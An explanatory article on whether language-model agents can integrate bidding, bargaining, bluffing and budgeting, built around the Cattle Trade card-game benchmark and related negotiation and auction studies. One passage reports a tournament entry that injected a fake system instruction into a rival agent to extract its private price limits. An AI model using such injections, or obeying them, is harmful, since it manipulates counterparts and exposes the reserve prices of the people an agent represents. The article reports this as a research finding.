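# Testing whether language model agents combine strategic skills in economic games

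## What it means for an agent to combine strategic skills

A language model agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, connected to software that lets it take actions such as placing an order, sending an offer or making a move in a game. Researchers compare these agents using benchmarks, which are standard tasks with a score. Many benchmarks measure one strategic ability at a time, such as bargaining over a price. A few put several agents into one economic game, where each must bid, bargain, bluff and manage its money, and where a decision in one part of the game changes what is possible in another. The people who build these combined games suspect that an agent can do well on separate tests and still play badly when it has to use the skills together. This is hard to test because an agent can lose a game for many reasons.

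### How a language model plays a game

A language model takes in text and produces text. It has no view of the board and no memory of the game between calls, so the software around it, called the harness, has to supply both. In *Cattle Trade*, Müller and Müller (2026) built a fairly typical harness for a card game about collecting farm animals.

When an agent must decide, the harness describes the game in plain language: the agent's own money and animals, its rivals' animals, the number but not the value of each rival's money cards, roughly the last ten events, and the legal moves. The model replies in JSON, a structured format, with one field for its reasoning and others for its move, such as a bid of 60 coins. The harness checks the move, updates the game and goes on to the next player. At the end of an agent's own turn, the harness calls the same model again, shows it what has happened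 and prompts it to revise its notes. The notes, up to about 300 tokens (word fragments) long, are included in every later description of the game. This cycle repeats for 50 to 60 turns.

On turn 40, an agent's only information about turn 5 comes from its notes and the cards still visible. An agent that loses track of a rival's spending may therefore have failed at note-taking rather than strategy. The harness also chooses some of the moves, so the score reflects both the model and the harness. If the model offers money cards it doesn't hold, the harness reports the error and prompts the model again. After a second failure, the harness picks the cards using a simple rule.

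### Four skills and one budget

Suppose a woman opening a café has 1,000 dollars for equipment. In the morning, an espresso machine worth 800 dollars to her comes up at auction. The only other serious bidder runs a café down the road. In the afternoon, she hopes to buy his spare coffee grinder, which is worth 400 dollars to her.

She will need four skills. Bidding means choosing how much to offer when rivals compete for the same thing. Negotiation means settling terms with one person, who can refuse. Deception means making someone believe something false. For example, she might bid briskly on the early lots to look richer than she is. Resource allocation means deciding how to divide a limited budget among purchases and when to spend it.

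Taken alone, the auction is easy. She should bid until the price reaches 800, since any lower price leaves her better off. But suppose she expects to get the grinder for 300, a gain of 100. If the machine costs 700 or less, she can afford both. If it costs 750, she gains 50 on the machine but has only 250 left, too little for the grinder, so she would have done better to lose the auction and gain 100 in the afternoon. Her limit should therefore be 700, which she can't work out from the auction alone.

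If the rival wins the machine, he may be short of cash by the afternoon and sell the grinder for less, which makes losing the auction less painful for her. But he also sees her bids. If she drops out after bidding 690 dollars, he knows she still has at least that much, so she won't get a lower price on the grinder by claiming she has little money.

He doesn't know how much the grinder is worth to her, and she doesn't know the lowest price he would accept. Both are private information. Suppose his lowest price is 250 and the most she would pay is 400. A sale then creates a total gain of 150, called the surplus, and the price determines how they split it. At 300, she gains 100 and he gains 50. If his lowest price were above 400, no price would benefit them both. A sale can also fail when there is a surplus to share. If she has spent 800 on the machine and has only 200 left, she can't pay his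 minimum of 250, and neither of them gains anything.

A broken folding bicycle in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which the company's Claude models traded its employees' belongings, shows how the division can shift. The same seller and the same buyer came to terms in two parallel runs of the market. With Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, acting for the seller, the bicycle went for 65 dollars. With the smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it went for 38. The bicycle was no better in one run than in the other; 27 dollars of surplus had moved from one person to the other. (The bicycle is an extreme case. Over all the items that sold at least twice, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more on average, against a median price of 12 dollars.)

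Agents can also accept a deal that loses them money, which is worse than getting a small share of the surplus. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had language models bargain over supply contracts. The weakest group accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

### Bluffs and false statements

A bluff that the rules allow differs from a false statement. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by making a statement she believes to be false to someone else, intending that person to believe it. An unmarried person who wears a wedding ring may deceive people, but she has not lied, because she has stated nothing. Similarly, an agent that bids briskly on the early lots in an auction may deceive its rivals without lying.

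Agents in Cattle Trade bluff through their moves. An agent can add cards worth zero to a face-down offer, and the opponent sees how many cards the offer contains but not their value. The agents cannot send each other messages, so they cannot lie to each other in words.

The line gets harder to draw once agents can talk. The café owner's statement "I can't go above 250" is false, but some philosophers would hesitate to call it a lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan hold that lying involves a breach of faith, which requires the speaker to think that the listener has good reason to believe her. It's not obvious that anyone haggling over a grinder thinks that. American legal ethics makes a similar distinction for lawyers. According to the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, a stated settlement position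 is ordinarily not a statement of material fact, but a false claim that is specific and checkable, such as a wrong cost figure, is not allowed. By that standard, the café owner could say "250 is my limit" but could not invent an offer of 250 from a shop across town.

Benchmarks also identify bluffs by what an agent does, regardless of why. Müller and Müller record a bluff whenever an offer consists entirely of zero cards, so their count doesn't distinguish an agent that is trying to deceive a rival from one that challenges the rival after running out of money.

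### Three things people mean by "combine"

The claim that a benchmark tests whether agents combine skills could be about the game, the skills an agent has, or how the agent decides.

A game can involve several skills even if an agent doesn't use them all. *SidConArena* (2026), for instance, describes a game with negotiation, production and sealed-bid auctions. The rules include all three even if an agent sits out every auction.

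An agent can bid, haggle, bluff and manage money without combining these skills. The café owner might bid up to 800 dollars for the machine, which would make sense if the auction were all that mattered, and have only 200 left for the afternoon. She then haggles patiently and bluffs convincingly, but the rival won't sell below 250. A judge who watched only the auction or only the haggling would still give her good marks.

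An agent can also let one skill govern another, as when she stops bidding at 700 because of the grinder. Only this counts as integration, because the decision in one part of the game depends, in the right direction, on the situation in another. A hand-written program can do it with a rule that limits bids whenever a later purchase is expected.

That dependence is hard to see in the record of a single game, but it would show if the auction were run twice, once with the grinder for sale in the afternoon and once without it. A bidder who integrates would stop at 700 with the grinder for sale and at 800 without it. A timid bidder who integrates nothing would stop at 700 both times, so the two bidders would look the same in the first auction.

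The looser usage is common. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) has a category called "integrated capability assessment" for tests of how well agents coordinate abilities such as reasoning, planning, tool use and memory. The category is reasonable, but a low score on such a test could come from poor coordination or from one poor ability, and the label doesn't indicate which.

### The claim behind Cattle Trade

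Müller and Müller write, "Passing individual tests does not guarantee joint competence." One agent that passes the separate tests and fails the combined one is enough to establish this. They also draw a much stronger conclusion, suggesting that the models in their experiments, mostly cheap and fast ones, have less trouble with the individual skills than with combining them reliably.

The stronger claim is best treated as a hypothesis, because the paper doesn't separately test whether the models can bid, bargain or bluff in the first place. Its main argument relies on code agents, which are programs that play by fixed rules. Two of the three beat most of the models, so simple rules are evidently enough for decent play. But the best of these programs keeps track of every card and payment it can observe, so it may be winning because it counts better, and counting is a single skill. Müller and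 Müller acknowledge that some of the models' errors may come from misreading numbers or from limits of working memory.

Whether agents can combine strategic skills matters because people have begun to let them negotiate and trade. Liang and Xu note that Walmart uses agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate smaller contracts with thousands of suppliers. In Project Deal, 69 employees let agents with a budget of 100 dollars each find goods, set prices and haggle for them, without anyone approving the purchases. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total. People with the weaker model got worse terms but rated their deals just as fair as everyone else did. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated consumer markets and likewise found that users with less capable agents lose money to stronger agents. The technical standards that agents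 use to communicate offer no protection because, as Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, they govern how messages travel but not whether the resulting bargain makes sense.

PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* reports that only 6% of consumers would let an agent make a purchase on its own. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at 50, 100 or 200 dollars, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). A cap takes over a small part of resource allocation from the agent. It limits how much the agent can waste, but it won't make the agent save 40 dollars now for something better later.

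An agent's mistake can easily be misread as a failure to combine skills. In Project Deal, an agent bought its owner the same model of snowboard he already had. The agent probably didn't know about the first snowboard, since the interviews in which employees briefed their agents took less than ten minutes. But the purchase could be mistaken for a case of haggling without considering what the money was for.

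### What would count as evidence

The clearest model for a test comes from outside games. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) compares having a language model apply two small skills to the same input in two successive calls with having it apply both in a single call. For a selected set of operations on digits, accuracy was 88.2% to 100% with two calls and averaged 0.9% to 6.4% with one. For edits to records, the corresponding figures were 99.0% to 100% and 1.1% to 7.6%. On matched inputs, the models could apply the skills separately but usually failed to combine them, which is the pattern needed to support the stronger claim about trading agents. However, median single-call accuracy was 100% when the digit skills had to be combined with operations the models had already seen in training. The tasks also involved no opponent or budget, so they show that such a failure can happen, but not that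 it happens in markets.

Other evidence supports this less directly. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models examples of simple tasks, then a task that needed several of those skills together. The examples sometimes made performance worse, because the models struggled to recognise which skill belonged where. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agents' failures, finds that agents that get most steps right often fail the whole task.

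Some of that last pattern is plain arithmetic. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors, will get through 50 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.98^50), even if it has no special trouble combining skills. Games are more forgiving than tasks that a single mistake can ruin, but a result is still evidence of a failure to integrate skills only if it is worse than we would expect from the agent's ordinary error rate on the parts.

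For trading agents, the claim would gain support if a model bid well in auctions and bargained well when each skill was tested separately, in situations taken from real games, but did clearly worse when the same decisions depended on each other. It would lose support if scores on the separate tests already predicted who wins, or if the losing agent turned out to be bad at one of the skills. Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction whose rules make it best to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. One model did so in every trial, and the other came close but bid the exact amount in only 3.3% of trials. If an agent misjudges an auction that simple, its overpaying in a complicated one can be explained without a failure to combine skills. If its play recovers once it is given a running tally of its rivals' money, the problem was memory. If it loses one game and wins the next with the same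 strategy, the difference may be due entirely to how the deck was shuffled.

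## Tests of one skill at a time

Tests of a single skill are easier to score than combined games because their designers can work out a good answer in advance. They remove or fix everything except one ability, then compare an agent's choices with that answer. Albayaydh and Zhao's auction, for example, had one best bid, so they could mark every answer as right or wrong. Nobody has worked out a good answer for a long game in which several agents bid, bargain and bluff.

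### Bargaining

Suppose a seller will accept 40 dollars or more for a desk, and a buyer will pay up to 70. The surplus is 30. At a price of 50, the seller gains 10 and the buyer gains 20.

The simplest score for a bargaining agent is its deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, but it doesn't measure how much the agent gains from each deal. If a buying agent meets this seller ten times and agrees every time at 65, it gains 50 dollars in total, or 17% of the 300 dollars available. If a second agent agrees eight times at 50 and walks away twice, it gains 160 dollars, or 53%. An agent's overall share of the surplus is its deal rate multiplied by its average share when it agrees, which for the second agent is 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53.

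Real agents show the same split. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The statistical agents extracted the most surplus, with aggressive offers that the other players often rejected. Delay can also reduce the surplus. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, models facing what the paper calls high-type buyers reached agreement 99.5% of the time. But they took an average of 2.88 rounds where ideally rational agents would have needed one, and after losses from the delay they kept 67.0% of the available surplus.

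An agent's share also depends on its opponent. In *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) had 13 models play each other in more than 80,000 two-player games. In one family of games, the players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that shrinks with delay. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best as the player who responds first. Mistral Large earned the most against it, despite ranking 11th of 13 overall in the proposer's role. No model was best against every opponent, so rankings from such games partly depend on which opponents are included. GTBench, an earlier set of tests based on classic games, also relies largely on models playing other models.

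### A counterpart with known rules

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built *TERMS-Bench* (2026) to remove this dependence. Their agents haggle over a single price with a program whose workings the researchers know completely and the agents don't.

In each negotiation, the program draws a hidden type for the counterpart: the worst price it would accept, how urgently it wants a deal, and whether its stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Fixed rules with some randomness then determine how a counterpart of that type behaves. It never accepts a price beyond its limit. Within that limit, it is more likely to accept as the offer improves and the deadline approaches. When it makes a new offer, it moves some fraction of the way from its last price towards its limit. For example, a seller with a limit of 40 that last asked for 60 and concedes a quarter of the difference would next ask for about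 55. A separate language model puts each decision into words, but only after the program has set the price.

Because the rules are known, Zhang and colleagues can work backwards from the last round to calculate how a near-ideal player would negotiate against this program. That player's strategy is optimal for the simulator but may not be the best way to bargain with people. Each agent played 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no possible deal, and every agent faced the same sequence of hidden types. The results below are for the 13 models and for three simple programs that give up a fixed percentage of the distance to their own limit with each offer.

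| Agent | Share of surplus | Possible deals closed | Belief error | Negotiations with a serious violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 0.222 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% | 0.218 | 1.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% | 98.2% | 0.229 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.0% | 99.8% | 0.260 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 99.7% | 0.271 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.8% | 97.5% | 0.228 | 0.61% |
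| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 0.228 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.4% | 98.2% | 0.237 | 2.06% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 99.1% | 0.212 | 1.50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.7% | 97.1% | 0.236 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 99.4% | 0.242 | 0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 0.247 | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 0.251 | 0% |
| Program conceding 30% | 38.7% | 99.9% | – | 0% |
| Program conceding 10% | 29.0% | 94.5% | – | 0% |
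| Program conceding 1% | 27.3% | 92.2% | – | 0% |

Apart from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, every model closed at least 95% of the possible deals, so the deal rate hardly distinguishes them. But their shares of the surplus ranged from 52.2% to 69.4%, and Doubao, which closed the most deals, had the lowest share of the twelve. GPT-4o-mini did worse than a program that makes almost no concessions. Even the best models earned only about 77% as much as the reference player.

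Only Qwen3.6-Plus ever agreed to a deal when no price could suit both sides, and it did so in 0.17% of those negotiations. Serious violations, such as offering a price worse than one's own limit, were more common. Even GLM-5.1, which came closest to the reference player, committed them in 1.33% of its negotiations.

The agents also had to report what they believed about the counterpart's type, but accurate beliefs did not reliably lead to good prices. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but came ninth on surplus. Among the leading models, errors in these beliefs stayed flat or grew over ten rounds of haggling, although each round supplied more evidence. All 13 models earned less when the counterpart's messages carried honest hints about its stance than when they carried few, by between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overreaction, with agents giving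 too much away to a friendly counterpart and playing erratically under pressure. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compares four models with human negotiators, reports that people adapted smoothly to the situation, while the models tended to fix on prices at the edge of the range where both sides gain, however strong or weak their position was.

Zhang and colleagues then replayed the same negotiations with more information to find the source of each model's losses. In one version, they gave the agent the best possible estimate of the counterpart's type based on the evidence so far. In another, they told it the actual type. If the estimate helps, the agent had been drawing poor conclusions from the evidence. If only the actual type helps, the evidence was too weak to identify it. Any gap to the reference player that remains when the agent knows the type comes from acting badly on correct information.

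The models failed for different reasons. For GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the gap remained even after it had learned the counterpart's type, so its problem was deciding what to do. For Claude Opus 4.7, a better estimate of the counterpart's type closed 1% of the gap, and knowing the true type closed the rest. (With the true type, it slightly outperformed the reference player, which is possible because the calculation behind the reference player is approximate.) Bargaining over one price therefore involves at least two abilities, working out what the other side wants and using that knowledge. A model can be good at one and poor at the other even in a game with no auction or budget.

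To check how much the ranking depended on the artificial prices, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test for eleven of the models with price histories for 831 products sold on Amazon. The order of the models barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order).

### A tournament of negotiators

A competition at MIT compared prompts rather than models. In February 2025, Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents, then ran over 180,000 negotiations between the agents. They report the results in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2026. The agents negotiated over a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

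Warm agents did better overall, although many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. One entry, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to win by ruthless tactics without regard for fairness. According to the press release on GlobeNewswire (2026), its counterparts routinely walked away, so it struggled to gain much value for itself. Dominant agents were good at claiming value, and an entry called "Therapist 2.0" combined dominance with warmth. Its instructions were to build rapport above all, and then to use what it had learned from listening to get as much as possible out of the deal.

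These results fit the desk's arithmetic, since a hard bargainer who gets 90% of the surplus in one negotiation out of four and nothing in the others averages 22.5%, less than an agent that always splits it evenly. They are also consistent with the success of the aggressive statistical agents, because a rejected offer hurts an agent less than a counterpart who leaves. However, the findings about warmth are associations across prompts that differed in many other ways, so better-written instructions may explain part of the effect.

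Another successful entry, "Inject+Voss", hardly bargained. It sent the other agent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking it to list its opening offer, a middle offer and its best and final offer, and promising that the answer would stay hidden. Many language models are trained to follow instructions, and the trick made the agent one of the best at claiming value. An agent can therefore score well through deception in a study meant to test negotiation.

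### Bidding

Auctions come closest to having known correct answers. In a first-price sealed auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. If she bids the full amount the item is worth to her, she gains nothing by winning. A lower bid increases her profit if she wins but makes winning less likely, a trade-off described in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026).

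Under some standard assumptions, the best compromise has an exact formula. Suppose there are n bidders. Each knows only her own value, all values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and everyone wants the highest average profit. Suppose also that each rival bids a fixed fraction c of his value. A bid of b beats one such rival if his value is below b/c, which happens with probability b/(100c). It beats all n − 1 rivals with that probability multiplied by itself n − 1 times. A bidder with value v therefore expects to earn

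(v − b) × (b/(100c))^(n−1).

The numbers 100 and c stretch or shrink this expression without moving its peak, so she only needs to maximise (v − b) × b^(n−1). Setting the derivative to zero gives (n − 1)(v − b) = b, and hence

b = v(n − 1)/n.

If everybody bids this fraction of their value, nobody can gain by changing only her own bid. In an auction with four bidders, a bidder with a value of 80 bids 60. She wins if all three rivals have values below 80, which happens 51% of the time, and earns 20 when she wins, for an average of 10.2. A bid of 70 would win more often but earn only 8.1 on average, and a bid of 50 would earn 8.9.

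*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares five models' bids with this formula in auctions with three bidders, where the correct bid is two thirds of the value. The error is the average distance between the actual and correct bids, as a percentage of the average correct bid. It was between 24% and 28% for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which nearly always erred by bidding too much. It was about 25% for human bidders, whose behaviour the researchers reconstructed from published experiments. The small model Llama-3-8B had an error of 38%, and GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, had an error of 0.08%.

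GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, solved the textbook auction but did much worse when the item was worth the same unknown amount to everyone and each bidder saw only a noisy estimate of it. The winner of such an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the most, so a careful bidder must bid lower to allow for this. Economists call the failure to do so the winner's curse. GPT-5-mini was off by 30% in this auction, although that figure rests on only 30 bids. Doing well in one kind of auction evidently doesn't guarantee doing well in another, even though both would count as tests of bidding.

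In some of the auctions, the harness raised the price in small steps and required bidders to say at each step whether they would stay in. GPT-5-mini stated the best strategy but never completed the procedure, so Shah and colleagues have no bids from it to score. Counting the missing bids as losses would have put the model last even though it had stated the best strategy.

In these tests, each bidder takes part in a single auction and has no budget to manage. AucArena, a benchmark from 2023, was closer to the café owner's problem because models bid on a series of items with limited funds.

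### Deception

Hidden-role games are the usual tests of deception. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers. The werewolves eliminate someone each night. During the day, all the players talk and vote on whom to throw out, so a werewolf survives by passing as a villager. Avalon similarly has a hidden team that tries to sabotage the others' missions.

Researchers often score these games by who wins, but wins are a crude measure of how well a model lies. A model playing a werewolf may lie well and still lose because its partner gave itself away. The software around the model also affects who wins. *AVCORP* (2026) lists earlier work that raised win rates in Avalon by adding a search through possible moves. More recent tests therefore score what happens during the game. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures how much an accusation changes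 an observer's beliefs about both the accuser and the accused.

*WOLF* (2025) scores deception and its detection separately. Over 100 games and 7,320 statements, the werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns, by omission, distortion, fabrication or misdirection. When other agents judged a statement deceptive, they were right 71% to 73% of the time, but their judgements overall were right only 52% of the time. The 31% measures how often the werewolves deceived, not how well. Much of the deception in such games may also fall short of lying. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a study by Milkowski and Weninger in which models mostly equivocated and seldom told outright lies.

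One part of GLEE tests deception in a market. The seller knows whether a product is good or bad, the buyer doesn't, and the seller earns the same from any sale. Over 20 rounds, the seller can exaggerate now or build a reputation that will help later. Shapira and colleagues found that buyers were less likely both to buy good products and to avoid bad ones when sellers could write free text instead of sending a simple signal. Because a lie can lose the seller future sales, lying in this game is closer to bluffing in trade than lying in Werewolf is.

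### Allocating a budget

The Colonel Blotto game is the purest test of allocation. Two players divide equal budgets among several contests, and whoever spends more on a contest wins it. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) presents the game as an election in which each player spreads 100 campaign trips over nine states. No allocation is best, because each one loses to some other.

The strategy that won the first two tournaments assigned 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13 trips to the nine states. Against a rival who makes about 11 trips to each state, it loses the four states where it makes few trips and wins the other five. In the second tournament, 207 human strategies competed against one strategy each from several popular language models, and people took all of the top ten places. People would probably have taken most of those places anyway, because they submitted far more strategies.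 Dagaev and colleagues therefore held a third tournament with equal numbers of human and model strategies. They conclude from the whole series that people did better because the models submitted simpler and more stereotyped allocations. Entries closed in autumn 2025, so newer models may do better.

Allocating a budget is harder when it has to last for many rounds. In *ALYMPICS* (Mao, Cai and colleagues, 2023), five copies of GPT-4 play residents of a drought-stricken town and bid for water every day for 20 days. Each resident starts with 8 health points and loses one on the first day without water, two on the second day in a row, three on the third, and so on. A resident can survive three days without water with 2 points left, but a fourth day is fatal. Someone short of money might save for three days and then bid everything on the fourth.

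The residents had different incomes and needed different amounts of water. When water was scarcest, the two with the lowest incomes each survived only one game in ten. Since the same model played every resident, these survival rates reflect incomes and needs more than skill. *K-Level Reasoning* (2024) later used the auction with equal budgets and equal needs, which makes the comparison fairer. In a sample reply from that paper, a player with 100 dollars says that a high bid would leave less for the coming days, then bids 60 on the first day. The player recognizes that today's bid affects tomorrow's, but does not calculate in the reply what tomorrow will cost.

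*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses a more flexible version of repeated bidding for a scarce resource. Each agent gets a share in proportion to its bid. If two agents bid 30 and 20 for 100 units, they receive 60 and 40. If all agents lowered their bids by the same proportion, they would get the same shares for less money, so the game also tests whether agents jointly keep their bids low without discussing it.

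### What the tests leave out

In TERMS-Bench, the agent haggles without rival buyers, and the counterpart's rule for accepting an offer depends on prices, timing and how quickly the agent concedes. The rule doesn't take into account what the agent writes, so the agent cannot persuade or bluff the counterpart with words. Shah and colleagues' standard auctions end after one sale, so the café owner's reason to stop at 700 dollars could never arise. Lying can bring a werewolf under suspicion but takes no money, so the werewolf never has to choose between spending on a lie and spending on something else. In the Blotto tournaments, players commit their whole budget before learning anything about their opponent.

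The water auction combines bidding with saving, but every resident sees how much money the others have left, so nobody can pretend to be richer or poorer than they are. Müller and Müller contrast Cattle Trade with tests of this kind because its players use the same money to bid, bargain and bluff.

In another version of TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues had seven models make a series of purchases from a running cash balance. They charged the agents for every round of talk and ended the session if the money ran out. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 had captured almost the same share of the surplus in the separate negotiations, 60.6% and 60.1%. With a shared balance, GPT-5.5 survived every session and was one of five models that finished with average balances of 380 to 443 dollars, while Grok averaged 110. This gap is weak evidence that Grok can bargain but can't manage money, because Grok had also broken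 more rules in the separate negotiations, and its average comes from only four sessions. It went bankrupt in one of them, which can lower the average a lot.

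## How the rules of Cattle Trade tie bidding, bluffing and spending together

Cattle Trade is a computer version of *Kuhhandel*, a German card game that Rüdiger Koltze designed and Ravensburger published in 1985. Players collect animals from a deck of 40 cards, four for each of ten animals, and score points only for complete sets of four. On each turn, a player either draws the top card and auctions it to the others, or challenges one rival for an animal they both own. In the four-player version that Müller and Müller used in their experiments, a game lasts 50 to 60 turns, with 40 spent drawing the deck and roughly 10 to 20 on challenges.

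Each player starts with money cards worth 90 coins in total: four 10s, one 50 and two zeros. Players must use this money for bids, for keeping animal cards they have put up for auction, and for face-down offers in challenges. Leftover coins are worth nothing at the end of the game, so money is useful only for winning animals.

### Why a set of chickens can be worth 1,830 points

Each complete set has a fixed value: 10 for chickens, 40 for geese, 90 for cats, 160 for dogs, 250 for sheep, 350 for goats, 500 for donkeys, 650 for pigs, 800 for cows and 1,000 for horses. A player's score is the total value of her sets multiplied by the number of sets she has.

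The multiplication favours players with many sets. In an example from Ravensburger's official rules, one player finishes with horses, goats and geese, which add up to 1,390, and scores 3 × 1,390 = 4,170. Another has pigs, sheep, dogs, cats and chickens, which add up to only 1,160, but with five sets she scores 5 × 1,160 = 5,800 and wins.

To see what one more set is worth, suppose a player has n sets with a total value of V. Her score is nV. A further set of value v raises it to (n + 1)(V + v), so she gains

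(n + 1)(V + v) − nV = V + (n + 1)v.

The first term, V, is there because all her old sets now count one more time. The new set counts n + 1 times. For a player who already holds the horses and the cows, V is 1,800 and n is 2, so the chickens add 1,800 + 3 × 10 = 1,830 points to her score. For a player with no sets, the chickens add 10 points.

| Sets already held | Score so far | Gain from chickens | Gain from donkeys |
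|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 500 |
| Cows | 800 | 820 | 1,800 |
| Horses, cows | 3,600 | 1,830 | 3,300 |
| Horses, cows, pigs | 7,350 | 2,490 | 4,450 |

To price a card, a bidder has to consider the animals each player has collected, which are visible to everyone. Players can calculate what a set would be worth to each player, but they can't see how much each player can pay. This differs from textbook auctions in which each bidder's value is hidden from the others.

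The formula also shows when to hinder a rival. If Ben holds the horses, the cows and three chickens, the fourth chicken is worth 1,830 points to him, and a player with no use for chickens may still want to keep it from him or make him pay a high price for it. She can't keep it forever, because under Ravensburger's rules challenges become compulsory once the deck is empty, and play continues until every set is complete.

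The formula gives the value of a whole set, and a single chicken is worth some fraction of that, depending on the chances of getting the other three. The value is also in points, which have no fixed exchange rate with coins, so a player works out a sensible price in coins by considering what else those coins could win.

### Auctions where the seller may buy

When Ben auctions a card, the other three players bid in multiples of 10. In the version used for the experiments, they bid or pass simultaneously. After each round, they learn the highest bid and can bid or pass again, and the auction ends once all three pass in the same round. If nobody bids in the first two rounds, Ben keeps the card for free.

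Otherwise he can either sell the card to the highest bidder at the price she bid, or pay her that price and keep the card. Müller and Müller call the second option the buy-right.

Suppose Ben is auctioning a horse worth 200 coins to him, and Ada has made the highest bid. If she bid 60, selling earns him 60, while buying the horse himself for 60 gains him 140, so he should buy. If she bid 120, selling earns him 120 and buying gains him only 80, so he should sell. At a bid of 100, the two options are equal. In general, an auctioneer should keep a card only if it is worth more than twice the highest bid, because keeping it means both paying that amount and giving up the chance to receive it.

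If Ada wants the horse, she has to bid more than 100. If she doesn't want it, she can still profit by bidding 90, because Ben will buy the horse and pay her the 90 coins. But if she has misjudged him and the horse is worth only 150 to him, he will sell, and she will have spent 90 coins on a card she doesn't need. As the auctioneer, Ben also has to sell if he can't afford the price. Ada therefore needs to estimate both how much Ben wants the horse and how much money he has left, which depends on his earlier bids.

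Business partners who want to separate sometimes use a similar procedure, the Texas Shoot-Out. One partner names a price for the whole company, and the other decides whether to buy or sell at that price. *The Texas Shootout under Uncertainty* (2022) finds that even partners with a financial reason to start the procedure would prefer the other to start it, because whoever names the price may have to buy when they would rather sell, or sell when they would rather buy. In Cattle Trade, the auctioneer always has the preferred role of choosing, and his rivals compete to name the price.

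### Every payment goes to a rival

In Cattle Trade, the winning bidder pays the auctioneer, who is also a rival player. Suppose Ada and Ben each have 90 coins, and Ada buys a sheep from Ben for 60. She now has 30 coins and he has 150, so she is behind by 120, twice the price of the sheep. Ben can now outbid her in other players' auctions. If he owns another sheep, he can also challenge her for the one he just sold her and pay with the coins she gave him. If Ben instead uses the buy-right to keep the sheep, he pays Ada.

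*Bidding chess* (2009) describes the same effect in a simpler game. Two players bid chips for the right to make the next move, and the winner pays her bid to her opponent. If both start with 100 chips, a player who bids 24 against 19 wins the move but falls behind by 76 chips to 124, when a bid of 20 would have been enough. The paper jokingly treats this as a lost game.

It matters who receives the money. *Bidding Mechanisms in Graph Games* (2019) compares games in which the winning bidder pays her opponent with games in which she pays a bank. When the game never ends and the players care about their long-run average result, their starting budgets affect the outcome if bids go to the bank, but not if they go to the opponent. The theorem doesn't carry over to Cattle Trade because it covers two-player games without a last round. In a game of 50 to 60 turns, money that Ada pays Ben may not come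 back to her before the game ends.

New coins enter the game only when someone draws a donkey. Every player then receives a payout before the auction begins: 50 coins for the first donkey, 100 for the second, 200 for the third and 500 for the fourth. With four players, the total grows from 360 coins at the start to 560, 960, 1,760 and finally 3,760, so more than half of the final total arrives with the last donkey.

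An agent that saves money therefore has to consider when to spend it. Ninety coins are as much as anyone has at the start, but less than a tenth of the average player's 940 at the end. Saving them for the last few auctions achieves little, while saving them for a cheap card two turns later may achieve a lot. The shuffle also makes it uncertain when more money will arrive. The fourth donkey is on average the 33rd of 40 cards, and in about 43% of shuffles it is among the last five. In those games, most of the money arrives with it when hardly any auctions remain, so the players have to spend it mainly in challenges.

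### Money without change

The money comes in cards of 0, 10, 50, 100, 200 and 500, and nobody gives change. A player who owes 60 and has only a 100 card pays 100. In auctions, the harness chooses the cards that overpay least.

This can make later small purchases expensive. Suppose Ada's first purchase costs 40. The harness pays with her four 10s, because that is the exact amount, and leaves her with the 50 and the two zeros. If she then wins an auction at 10, she will have to pay 50. If someone challenges her, the smallest counteroffer above zero she can make is also 50.

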